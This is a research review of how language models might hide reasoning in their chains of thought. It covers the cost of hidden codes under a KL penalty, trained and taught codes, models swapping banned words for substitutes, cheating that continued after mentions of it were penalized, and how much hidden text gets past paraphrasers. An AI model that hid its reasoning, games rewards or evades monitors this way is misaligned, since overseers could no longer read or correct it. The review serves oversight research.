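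This is a good argument against codes made of misplaced commas, but a weaker one against codes that rely on choosing between synonyms or between two ways of opening a sentence. These choices break no rule of grammar, and the model may be as uncertain about them as it is about content.

The commenter also proposed comparing the trained model's predictions with those of the reference model. Disagreement about punctuation or synonyms would suggest a code, and developers could penalize changes to those choices more heavily. Ray found the extra penalty interesting but doubted the comparison, because training for a better score shifts every prediction to some degree and the developer has no reference model that gained the skill without the code.

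*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how much a message helps its intended receiver with how much it helps a second party, called the sentinel. In its illustrative example, the receiver's score rises from 15% to 85%, while the sentinel's rises only from 15% to 45%. The gap suggests hidden content without anyone having to judge which wordings are normal, but the method needs a task on which to score both parties.

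### What a code costs under the penalty

The commenter's corrected point can be turned into a price. Suppose training maximizes

expected reward − b × KL

where b is the weight of the penalty and KL is the divergence from the reference model, measured in nats (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats). Let the reference model consider 2^k wordings equally likely, and let a hidden message of k bits determine which one the trained model writes. The trained model gives that wording a probability of 1, where the reference gives it 1/2^k, so the divergence is

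KL = ln(1 ÷ (1/2^k)) = k ln 2

A complete code therefore pays only if the gain in reward exceeds b k ln 2.

A hidden code diverges least from the reference model when it chooses between equally likely wordings. If the reference model's choice of words doesn't depend on the message, any scheme needs at least k ln 2 nats of KL divergence on average to convey k bits. Uneven choices require more, which is why a code that uses odd grammar needs a larger divergence. When the reference model writes one form 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, using them to send one bit takes about 2.3 nats, more than three times the minimum.

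For an original illustration, not a result from the literature, take 18 equally likely openings for an answer and a gain in reward of 0.26, two figures borrowed from the training experiments in the next section. The cost is ln 18 = 2.89 nats, and the break-even weight is

b = 0.26 ÷ 2.89 ≈ 0.09

The calculation assumes that each of 18 messages is equally common, that later steps decode the opening perfectly, and that the penalty adds up over the whole answer. If the developer averaged the penalty over 100 tokens instead, it would be a hundredth as large for the same code. The calculation also leaves out the penalty for changing how later steps respond, which would lower the break-even weight. But one bit might be enough to get the whole gain. The model could then divide the openings into two groups of nine and choose freely within a group. This would reduce the penalty to 0.69 nats and raise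 the break-even weight to about 0.38.

A penalty above the threshold weakens a code but does not rule it out. With the later steps fixed, the best policy multiplies each wording's reference probability by e^(reward/b) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the 0.26 is the gain over random openings, this policy uses the right opening 94% of the time at b = 0.05, 56% at 0.09 and 19% at 0.2, compared with 6% by chance.

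The penalty also applies when the model states a clue openly. If the reference model, given the same clue, would state it outright with probability p, then always stating it incurs a penalty of ln(1/p) nats, however many bits the clue contains. At p = 0.3 the penalty is 1.2 nats, less than that for a two-bit code. At p = 0.001, as might be the case for a newly coined term, it is 6.9 nats, and a code incurs a smaller penalty for messages of up to nine bits. Ray's reply about unusual ideas therefore works for short messages. For longer ones, stating the message openly would incur the smaller penalty, unless training penalized openness in some other way.

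KL divergence also appears in a standard definition of how well a message is hidden, which may explain why Ray's original claim was tempting. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* explains that a code is perfectly secure by this definition if the divergence between ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages is zero. The code with 18 openings meets that standard for a reader who doesn't know the messages, since each opening still appears once in 18 answers. But the divergence in training is 2.89 nats, because the penalty compares the two models on the same prompt, and the prompt determines the message and therefore the opening.

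### Why training might never find a profitable code

All of this assumes that the later steps can already read the code. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) describes why this is difficult when a speaker and a listener learn at the same time. The speaker's signals are random at first, so the listener can't learn anything from them. As long as the listener's actions don't depend on the signal, the speaker's choice of signal doesn't affect the reward.

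A language model would use the same weights to write and read a hidden code, but it would still have to learn to do both. A commenter on Roger's essay called this a massive coordination problem inside the network, since the parts that encode and decode would have to change together. Ordinary words avoid the problem because the model already connects them with their meanings.

The penalty makes this harder, as in the earlier example with "so" and "thus". If success earns a reward of 1, a 56% lean in both the first step and the later guess raises the average reward by 0.0072. Each lean also adds about 0.0072 nats of divergence from the reference, which the penalty multiplies by b, so the gain from the two leans exceeds the penalty only if b is below roughly 0.5. If only the first step leans, success stays at 50%, and the penalty pushes the wording back towards the reference. A weak code can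 therefore grow under a light penalty, but only if both leans happen to appear together.

*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. When sending a signal lowers an agent's reward and signals have no meaning in advance, two agents may never begin to communicate, even though both would gain more reward than they lost. A KL penalty lowers reward in this way.

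In *Some negative steganography results*, Roger reported that simple training had failed to produce even a one-bit code. He compared learning a code to learning the XOR function, whose output depends on whether two inputs differ. Neural networks can learn XOR, but they learn linear functions much more easily. A code has the same structure as XOR because the reward depends on whether the wording and the guess match, and neither predicts it alone. Roger warned that his quick experiments were weak evidence about what a well-tuned training run would do.

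Hidden calculations are harder to discover than one-bit messages because a partial record may be useless. Suppose an answer depends on ten yes-or-no results, and the code helps only if the wording records all ten. Random wording would record all ten correctly in one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers on average. If blind guesses succeed half the time, about 512 of those answers earn the reward, which doesn't distinguish the answer with the correct record from the lucky guesses. Schulz and colleagues likewise note that a realistic outcome reward supplies one bit per attempt, and that the model must discover for itself that a running record would help.

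A code could get around this problem by starting as a chance correlation, as Gwern imagined, or by coming from another model's text. Training might also amplify a link between message and wording that already exists. Roger suspected this had happened in *Hidden in Plain Text*, a 2024 paper that reported more success than he had, because the codes it found were easy for people to understand. To test this, he proposed using the receiver from the end of training to decode messages from halfway through. If it decoded them better than the halfway receiver did, the link would have existed before the receiver learned to use it.

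A developer can also train a model on worked examples of a code, so that the model doesn't have to find one itself. Schulz and colleagues did this, and several models still failed to learn hidden calculation within the training budget. When a model fails to develop a code under reinforcement learning, it may therefore be because it never found one, or because it couldn't have used one even if it had.

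### The conditions the arguments imply

Taken together, the arguments imply that encoded reasoning needs four conditions:

- The task requires intermediate steps that do not fit into one forward pass.
- Stating those steps openly has a cost, such as a penalty from a monitor, a charge for length or a wording that the reference model would rarely produce.
- The penalty on drift is weak enough. A complete code of k bits has to earn more than b k ln 2, and it also has to be cheaper than openness.
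- Training has a path to the code, whether through an existing link, examples, or enough attempts for writing and reading to develop together.

The first condition does not apply to a model that only passes on a fact it was given. The developer largely controls the second and third. If the developer doesn't penalize the content or length of the reasoning, the model has much less incentive to hide it, and a heavier KL penalty increases the reward the model loses for each bit it encodes.

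However, the penalty for using a code depends on the reference model. If the reference model had already learned the code from another model's text, using it would add little or nothing to the penalty, and the penalty would help to preserve it.

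## Training experiments: when encoding has and has not appeared

Researchers have tested these arguments by training models in very different ways. In some experiments they gave the model a finished code to copy, and in others they only penalized certain words. The clearest case of networks developing a hidden code by themselves involves images and predates chain-of-thought reasoning.

### How an image model hid its input

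CycleGAN learns to translate images from one style into another without matched pairs of examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and a second, G, turned maps into photographs. Training pushed F and G to produce images that two other networks would classify as genuine. It also pushed them to keep the error ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ small, so that a photograph x translated into a map and back would closely match the original. The same applied to maps in the other direction.

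These aims conflict because a map omits most of what a photograph shows. Many photographs, with different roof colors or trees in different places, correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid gray there. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast in areas of the map that looked empty, they found a faint pattern of fine detail.

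They then added noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of about three of the 256 brightness levels, too little for a viewer to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels damaged it much less. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint detail rather than the visible map.

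Parts of the code could also be combined. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. G didn't always draw a tree when they added one of these changes to the map of an entirely different scene.

The networks hid roof patterns in faint detail because doing so avoided two penalties, although nobody had rewarded them for hiding anything. The judges penalized maps that openly showed the patterns, and the reconstruction error penalized maps that lost them. As one remedy, Chu and colleagues planned to investigate adding an extra image channel to the map to hold the information instead.

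F could learn the code easily because a gradient passed through the map. A gradient records how much the error would change if each number in the calculation moved slightly. For one weight w in network F, it is

∂E/∂w = Σᵢ (∂E/∂yᵢ) × (∂yᵢ/∂w)

where E is the reconstruction error and yᵢ is one of the pixel values in the map. The first factor gives the direction in which to nudge that pixel so that G reconstructs the photograph better. A color image of 256 × 256 pixels, for instance, has 196,608 such values, and every training photograph supplies a direction for each of them. G doesn't need to know a code beforehand. If its output is even slightly sensitive to a pixel, training can adjust F to exploit this and adjust G to become more sensitive. Chu and colleagues saw signs of this cooperation, since the change needed to make G produce a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on.

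Sampled words don't work this way. Nothing lies halfway between "so" and "thus", so the gradient stops at the choice of word. In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

(R − R̄) × ∇ log p

where R is the reward for one chain of thought, R̄ is the average reward, and p is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. With an outcome reward, the same number R − R̄ applies to every token in the chain, and the model gets no direct information about wordings it didn't try.

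Roger and Greenblatt cite CycleGAN as a demonstration that AI systems can learn complex steganographic schemes "in the wild". That is fair for networks trained with gradients passing between them, but it is little evidence of how readily a language model would learn to hide a code in words. CycleGAN would be a much closer precedent for a model that passes continuous internal states from one reasoning step to the next, if developers trained it by sending gradients through those states.

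### A code that the model copied from examples

In October 2023 Roger and Greenblatt published a demonstration of encoded reasoning in a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They chose a task in which sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, would help the model perform well. The model had to answer political questions as a particular user would. It had to infer the user's politics from a short biography that gave a year of birth and said whether the user liked the president elected when they were a certain age.

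To agree with a user who was born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22, the model has to calculate the year 1972, recall that the Republican Richard Nixon won, and conclude that the user is probably conservative. If the user disliked the president, the conclusion reverses. GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't do this reliably without intermediate steps.

Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned several versions of the model, each with three passes over 2,000 demonstrations. One version learned to answer directly, and another learned to write out its reasoning openly before answering. A third learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences about considering the question and then answer with no visible reasoning. Each sentence stood for one of the 18 US presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, and every demonstration used the sentence for the correct year.

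The version that answered directly agreed with the user's politics 54% of the time, compared with 80% for the version with the coded openings. With a coded opening, the model could do the calculation in two steps. It worked out the year before it began to write and recorded it in the opening, and could then read it back when it chose an answer. To the user, the response looked like an independent opinion with a polite introduction.

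The improvement might have come from the extra words rather than the code, since even meaningless tokens let a model do more computation. Roger and Greenblatt tested this by fine-tuning another version to start with one of the same 18 sentences, chosen at random. It did no better than the version that answered directly, so the improvement came from matching the sentence to the year.

In two of the six training runs with the code, the model didn't learn to use it accurately, even though every demonstration contained the right sentence. The 80% is an average over all six runs, so if the two failed runs stayed at 54%, the other four averaged about 93%. A model that learned the code therefore probably got most of the available benefit.

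This experiment shows that a model from 2023 could use a code it was taught, but not that a model would invent one. The researchers designed the code, chose which intermediate result it should carry and supplied thousands of correct uses, so the model didn't have to discover a code itself. The code also held only one of 18 values, or about 4.2 bits, and the model used it once per answer. To hide a long calculation, a model would need to write and read such values repeatedly, which several models failed to learn from worked examples in the later experiments by Schulz and colleagues.

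The incentive in the experiment is more realistic than the training method. Roger and Greenblatt point out that developers often train models both to write reasoning annotators approve of and to reach answers annotators consider correct. These goals conflict when annotators prefer an answer because it flatters them but would object to reasoning that said so. They thought a model could learn to resolve this conflict with a code during reinforcement learning, if it could "explore" its way into one. They left that question to later work.

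### Rewards for unreadable reasoning

Other than teaching a model a code, the most direct way to encourage encoding is to reward reasoning that an overseer can't use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes an arithmetic environment that does this. One reward depends on solving the problem, another is given when a monitor rejects the model's chain of thought, and a third depends on how much information the chain holds for the model itself. If the model needs a chain of thought to solve the problem, an optimal policy is to write reasoning that it can read and the monitor cannot.

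When the researchers added the reward for rejection, the model learned to write chains that the monitor almost always rejected. Rejection alone is weak evidence of a code, because the model could also put its reasoning outside the section marked for it, which helped make the monitor reject the rest as incomplete. The reward also favors text that looks wrong to the monitor, while most writers on the subject worry about pressure toward a hidden code, which has to look right. When a monitor rejects nearly every chain, the developer can at least tell that it no longer works.

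### Penalties on particular words

Skaf and colleagues came closer to ordinary process supervision in their 2025 experiments. They rewarded a model for correct answers and penalized it for using certain strings of characters in its reasoning:

reward = task reward − penalty on the chain of thought

A simple program searched the text for forbidden strings. The researchers chose strings that the model would normally need to solve the task, such as the names of the things it had to track. They did not give the model a code or tell it to hide anything. A model earned the highest reward if it kept the information but changed the words.

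In the first task, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about three billion parameters, multiplied two numbers by breaking the problem into parts. When the researchers banned the multiplication sign, the model wrote the word "times". When they banned that and several related words, it switched to a typesetting command for multiplication. In the final round they banned about 70 symbols and expressions, and the model used an unlisted character nearly identical to a banned one. The penalty removed the listed strings, but anyone reading the text could still see that the model was multiplying.

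The second task left less room for synonyms. Each question gave the starting side of a coin and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before, and the same model had to name the final side. The researchers penalized the words "heads" and "tails", and later their initials. In successful runs the model tracked the coin with other letters, though not always the same pair. Some pairs seem arbitrary, but S and D, which more than one run used, may not be, since they are also the initials of "same" and "different", the relations in the question.

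Skaf and colleagues checked that the letters carried information the model used. A trained model solved 98% of 320 problems correctly. When they started its reasoning with the label for the first flip but no letter, its accuracy was still 98%. When they also filled in a fixed letter, accuracy fell to 55% or 56%, depending on the letter. A model that relies on the letter should score about this, because a fixed letter is right for roughly half the problems, and when it is wrong, every later step starts from the wrong side.

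The third task tested whether a substitution would extend to words the model had never been penalized for using. GenPRM-7B, a larger model, read stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed. The penalty applied to the characters' names, and the test stories included names that had not appeared in training.

Early in training, the model nearly stopped using names and its answers got worse. It then found other ways to refer to the characters, including nicknames, initials, altered capitalization and generic nouns, and its performance recovered. Open use of names settled at an intermediate level. The substitutes began to appear almost as soon as training started, both for the names in the training stories and for the new ones, so the model had learned more than a list of replacements.

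It is less clear how much of this was encoding, because some of the changes may be damage to the reasoning rather than a way of preserving it. Skaf and colleagues classified the substitutes by reading the chains of thought, and their categories include nonsense syllables and misplaced punctuation. In one sample, the model decided that the name in the question was a typing error and used a different character's name instead. They also ran their fixed-letter test only on the coin task. For the stories, the evidence that the model relied on its substitutes is that performance fell and then recovered.

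The encoding generalized, but only from some character names to others within the same kind of story. A language model can already replace any name with a nickname or an initial, a skill it gets from its training text. The experiments don't show that a model penalized for one kind of content would start to disguise another kind. Skaf and colleagues raise the concern that a penalty on something trivial, such as profanity, might teach a model to obscure its reasoning in dangerous situations too, but they leave testing this to future work.

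Small details of the set-up could also lead the model to a substitution. In early runs on the stories, the researchers instructed the model to give its final answer in lowercase, intending only to set the format. The model began to write the characters' names in lowercase as well, which got them past the filter. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts.

### Hidden code or new vocabulary

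Skaf and colleagues call these results steganographic, and the results fit their definition. It requires that a given monitor fail to detect the reasoning and that the model use particular tokens in that reasoning to solve the task. Whether the results meet the first requirement depends on the monitor. For example, a program that searches for "heads" will miss a record written in other letters.

Under Roger and Greenblatt's narrower definition, in which the message is hidden in text that appears to carry none, the result is better described as a change of vocabulary. A coin record written in unfamiliar letters plainly carries information, because it has one entry for each flip, in order. A reader who knows the question can work out what the letters mean within a few lines. The same reader would have no such clues if the sentence "To begin, I will look at both sides of the question" were used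 as a code for an election year.

The finding still matters for developers because many filters look for particular words, and penalizing a word can make such a filter useless while leaving the reasoning in place. Skaf and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test monitors that understand language, so their results don't show whether stronger monitors would push a model from new vocabulary towards a real hidden code.

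### Why a two-letter code was hard to find

Skaf and colleagues found it difficult to get a model to produce a code in the coin task, even though the task seems to offer the easiest possible code, replacing one letter with another. They tuned the training extensively to help the model explore. In the final version, they trained three runs from different random starting points for six hours each, and only one reached a high total reward.

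They made several changes for that purpose. The penalties started in stages, so that the model could first learn the task. The training also rewarded varied output, because otherwise the model tended to settle on one fixed way of writing. A separate penalty for very short responses kept it from dropping the chain of thought altogether. They also designed the penalty on words so that removing the last few would pay well. For n forbidden strings, each counted in full, it was

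penalty = 1 − e^(−0.075n)

With ten forbidden strings the model lost 0.53. Removing one of the ten saved 0.04, while removing the last remaining one saved 0.07.

A rough calculation shows that the KL penalty, which had a weight of only 0.001, can't explain the difficulty. If the original model would write a given replacement letter with a probability of one in a million, each use adds ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats of divergence, and ten uses add a penalty of 10 × 13.8 × 0.001 = 0.14. Ten of the forbidden initials, counted at 0.8 each, added a penalty of 0.45, so a complete code would have lowered the total penalty.

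But the same improbability makes the code hard to discover. The model wrote 256 responses per batch, with ten flips in each, so it had 2,560 chances per batch to try the replacement letter. If the probability were one in a million each time, the model would try the letter about once in 390 batches. The real probabilities are unknown, and the push for variety must have raised them, but the example shows why training can fail to find a code that would be easy to use.

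The first attempt also risks much more reward than it can gain. Replacing one of ten forbidden initials increases the reward by about 0.03. If the unfamiliar letter causes a mistake in a later step and makes the answer wrong, the model loses 0.9, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. A single replacement therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a wrong answer by less than about four percentage points.

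Two further tests support the view that the model's main obstacle was discovering an encoding. When the researchers suggested a particular substitution in the prompt, the model learned it faster and more reliably. When they inserted successful examples into the training batches, learning sped up as their share rose from zero to 10%. Skaf and colleagues call this weak but promising evidence that current models would have trouble finding strictly encoded reasoning without help. Roger's earlier failure to train even a one-bit code is consistent with this.

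Three runs of a small model on one artificial task can't show how often a frontier model would succeed. The training used two graphics processors, and a commercial run would give the model far more attempts. A more varied task might also produce more varied wording to select from.

In March 2026, OpenAI began to report how often a model can control the wording of its reasoning when asked. One test is to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome", which is very similar to what the penalty on forbidden strings required. As The Decoder reported in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities found success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

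The study also found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control more than tenfold. This is encouraging because it suggests that outcome reward alone doesn't make a model better at controlling its wording. In the open models, however, control increased with size.

GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its reasoning much more often than earlier models did. *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI found a rate of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Earlier models' inability to avoid a word on request is therefore no longer a reason for reassurance about frontier models in general.

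This is not yet encoded reasoning, since a model that avoids "chromosome" may simply write "strand of DNA". When Astra learned that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought at all. Leaving out the reasoning is a serious problem for a monitor, but it requires no code. The improvement matters because a model that can vary its wording at will has more ways to find, by chance, a substitution that training can reinforce.

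### Penalties on bad intentions

A developer is more likely to penalize a bad plan than a list of letters. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied models that engaged in reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. According to Skaf and colleagues, training against mentions of such a hack removed those mentions from the chain of thought but didn't stop the hacking.

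This result is the strongest warning in these experiments against using the chain of thought as a training target. It shows obfuscated reasoning under a pressure that a well-meaning developer might apply, but it doesn't show a hidden code. Skaf and colleagues point out that nobody had established that the remaining text carried the information the model needed to cheat. The model might have worked that information out inside its forward passes, without relying on which tokens it wrote. If the hack was simple enough, the model could drop the incriminating sentence and still cheat.

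The two explanations call for different responses. If the plan fits into a forward pass, decoding the text will not recover it. If the text contains the plan in disguise, changing the wording should disrupt the cheating, much as the fixed letters disrupted the coin record. In either case, an overseer who relies on the visible reasoning will not see the plan just by reading it.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

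The obvious precaution is not to score the chain of thought at all, but developers can score it unintentionally. In current reinforcement learning, a second language model often grades each attempt by reading a record of it. If that record includes the reasoning, the training becomes a form of process supervision.

Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research lists the incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number in Opus 4.6, near the end of training.

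OpenAI built a system to detect similar errors and found them in the training of several of its models. To look for signs of harm, it compared the scores that the graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable effect. It also tracked a general score for how well monitors can understand a model's reasoning, which stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found this score unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

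Redwood Research examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed that the accident had probably done little damage and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. The remaining doubt is about rare effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down only there, the penalty would affect 15 in every million of the model's attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without any change in its general score.

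The reviewer guesses that this frontier training run may have involved ten trillion tokens, so even a rate of fifteen in a million would put 150 million of them in penalized attempts. Nobody outside the company knows the true figure, and researchers have not established how much training it takes to suppress a rare kind of statement. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning on the chain of thought did not change the properties the company measured, and nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than the released models had. The reviewer accepts these results but notes that other properties, such as whether a model admits to bad goals, might change faster.

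On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that they include hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they are not evidence that every past or current run followed them.

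If developers follow the rule, models have one less direct reason to disguise their reasoning, because a grader that isn't given the chain of thought can't reward a model for wording it acceptably.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports experiments in which penalizing the final answer also changed the reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on text puzzles. They describe one way this can happen even if the penalty is never applied to the chain of thought. Each token depends on the text before it, so reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. The researchers suggest that developers could use separate models for the reasoning and the answer, but this mechanism would remain because the second model would still read what the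 first one wrote.

Redwood Research also notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model might inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor even if no grader ever sees the new model's reasoning. The reviewer thinks both routes could plausibly matter more than the small share of accidental grading, and warns against treating accidental grading as the main threat. Hiding reasoning from graders is still worth doing, but developers also need to check whether monitors can follow the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates how well monitors can do this, both during training and before deployment.

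The table lists the image model first, then the other experiments, starting with those that taught or rewarded encoding most directly. It also includes the packing puzzle of Schulz and colleagues.

| Experiment | Pressure applied | Did the researchers teach the encoding? | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN, 2017 | Realistic images and accurate reconstruction, with gradients through the image | No | A faint hidden signal that carried the missing detail |
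| Sycophancy demonstration, 2023 | Imitation of 2,000 examples | Yes, in full | A hidden code for one intermediate result; two of six runs failed to learn it |
| Packing puzzle, 2026 | Reward for the answer to a hidden calculation | The prompt described it | Hidden intermediate results in the larger model, none in the smaller one |
| Arithmetic with a reward for rejection, 2026 | Rewards for correct answers, for rejection by a monitor and for information that the model itself could use | No | Chains that the monitor almost always rejected, which does not by itself establish a code |
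| Multiplication, 2025 | Reward for correct answers, penalty on words and symbols for multiplying | No | Synonyms and look-alike symbols that a person can read |
| Coin flips, 2025 | Reward for correct answers, penalty on "heads", "tails" and their initials | No | Substitute letters that the model relied on; one of three final runs succeeded |
| Stories about characters, 2025 | Reward for correct answers, penalty on names | No | Nicknames, initials and other substitutes, including for new names |
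| Penalty on reward hacking, 2025 | Training against mention of the hack | No | The mention disappeared and the cheating continued; no code demonstrated |
| Accidental grading at OpenAI, reported in 2026 | Some graders could see the reasoning | No | No clear loss of monitorability, though rare effects remain possible |

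## How many hidden bits a piece of text can carry

Language models rarely develop a code on their own, so in 2023 there was nothing to test a defense on. Roger and Greenblatt wanted to know whether a paraphraser, a model that rewords text while keeping its meaning, would destroy a hidden message. They wrote the codes themselves and measured how much of each message survived.

### When a code written by people gives an upper bound

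Roger and Greenblatt argued that training a model to hide information well would take a lot of resources and might still miss strategies that a longer training run would find. They instead built their encoders and decoders as ordinary programs that could call language models any number of times. Such programs can use tools that a model lacks while it is writing, such as a hash function or a secret key shared with the decoder in advance.

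If these programs hide information at least as well as a model could, the amount they get past a defense is an upper bound on the amount the model could get past it. The bound also applies only to text and paraphrasers similar to those tested.

A developer would train the paraphraser after fixing the weights of the model whose text it rewrites, so the paraphraser could adapt to the model's code without the code changing in response. Roger and Greenblatt therefore left out tricks that exploit the quirks of one paraphraser, such as hidden instructions to it, because training could remove those weaknesses, though they didn't train a paraphraser to confirm this.

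### The four steps of the test

The encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that encodes the string. The string is random so that the decoder can't guess it from the question. The paraphraser then rewrites the answer. The decoder sees the question and the rewritten answer, and tries to recover the string. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing.

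Both scores are necessary. Training would select against a code that spoils the answers, so the capacity of such a code is weak evidence of what a trained model would do. Similarly, a paraphraser that returned blank text would remove every hidden bit but would be useless. The quality score was the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer from another model. Roger and Greenblatt also scored answers with no hidden message, to measure how much hiding one lowered the quality.

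GPT-3.5-Turbo was chosen to paraphrase answers from the stronger GPT-4 because a paraphraser has to be too weak to read the hidden message and carry it over into the new text. One version of the paraphraser saw only the answer and had to keep all its information. The other, called context-aware, also saw the question and had to keep only the information relevant to it.

### Turning a success rate into bits

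Capacity is the average number of bits that the decoder's output reveals about the message. Roger and Greenblatt estimated it from a single measurement, the fraction of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Here n is the message length in bits and f is the fraction of messages recovered. If every message arrived intact, the capacity would be n bits. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that the channel adds. An outcome with probability p adds p log₂(1/p) bits of uncertainty. The correct message comes out with probability f, which gives the second term. The formula assumes that a failed attempt is equally likely to produce any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages, so each has probability (1 − f)/(2ⁿ − 1), and together they give the third term.

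Suppose the message has 30 bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly from one answer in ten. The second term is 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33. The third is 0.9 × 30.15 = 27.14. The capacity is therefore

30 − 0.33 − 27.14 = 2.53 bits

This is a little less than fn, which is 3 bits here and is a good approximation for long messages. The two differ because the decoder's output doesn't show which answers are successful.

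The formula counts a message only if all of it arrives. If the first 15 bits of a 30-bit message always survived and the paraphraser always scrambled the other 15, the decoder would get the whole message right by luck about once in 33,000 answers. The formula would then give a capacity near zero, even though 15 bits got through every time.

Roger and Greenblatt checked for this with two other estimates. One treats each bit as a separate channel and would find all 15 bits in that example. But in the earlier case, where all 30 bits arrive together in one answer out of ten and are otherwise scrambled, it would report only about 0.2 bits. The other counts how many bits of each message changed, and tends to come out too high because it fits noise. The choice of method made little difference to their results, so they probably did not miss a large capacity because of partial recovery.

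### Six schemes and two sets of questions

Two of the six schemes adapt watermarks. In cycle-shifting, the message determines which tokens the model slightly favors, and the decoder looks for the message that best fits the tokens in the text. Balanced marking is similar but divides the tokens into groups of about equal probability. Both need access to the model's output probabilities, so Roger and Greenblatt used Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta.

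The other four schemes rely on instructions to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4:

- With acronyms, the model works a 30-bit string into its answer, usually as an invented acronym or name.
- With ages, it begins by claiming one of 64 ages, which holds six bits.
- With introductions, it begins with one of 16 stock sentences, which holds four bits.
- With scratchpads, it first plans a way to hide 30 bits in that particular answer, and the decoder tries to work out the plan.

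Roger and Greenblatt used 256 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset, which leave a writer many free choices, and 254 math questions from the AQUA-RAT dataset, which leave fewer. For the math questions, they judged only the quality of the reasoning, not whether the final answer was correct, because a paraphraser can easily copy a one-letter answer.

Some schemes carried several bits per answer without a noticeable loss of quality, but after paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Only the acronym and scratchpad schemes, which damaged quality the most, still carried more than 1 bit. Giving the paraphraser the question helped considerably. A claim about age, for example, is irrelevant to a math problem, so a paraphraser that had the question could drop it.

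The headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte (about 1,000 characters of English) follows from the 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt say an AQUA-RAT answer is around 750 bytes long, and 2 bits in 750 bytes is 2.7 bits per kilobyte.

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this figure also depends on developers penalizing abnormal text. The acronym scheme shows why. A message gets through only if the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't. If each independently detects a message of n bits with probability q, the capacity is roughly nq(1 − q). With 30 bits and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages out of ten. A separate check for suspicious answers ruled out the blatant versions of the scheme. But when they adjusted it to look less suspicious, it still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality.

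These averages can hide rare but complete successes. The formula implies that a 30-bit scheme with a capacity of 2 bits delivers its whole message about 8% of the time. That chance may be worth taking for someone trying to pass on one short secret, but a model that needs the message to finish a calculation would usually fail.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte amounts to

A text has room for far more hidden bits than this. Roger and Greenblatt added up the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's word choices are, of each token in Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to the AlpacaEval questions. The answers averaged 783 bits and 1,274 characters, or about 615 bits per kilobyte. A code that leaves the model's writing statistically unchanged can only replace its random choices with message bits, so it can't carry more than that. The 3 bits per kilobyte that survive are about 0.5% of this limit.

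For the math questions, the entropy was 521 bits in 807 characters, and the percentage is almost the same. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the schemes that did best against the paraphraser ran on other models. A code can also exceed the ceiling by making the text less predictable, but this makes the code easier to notice.

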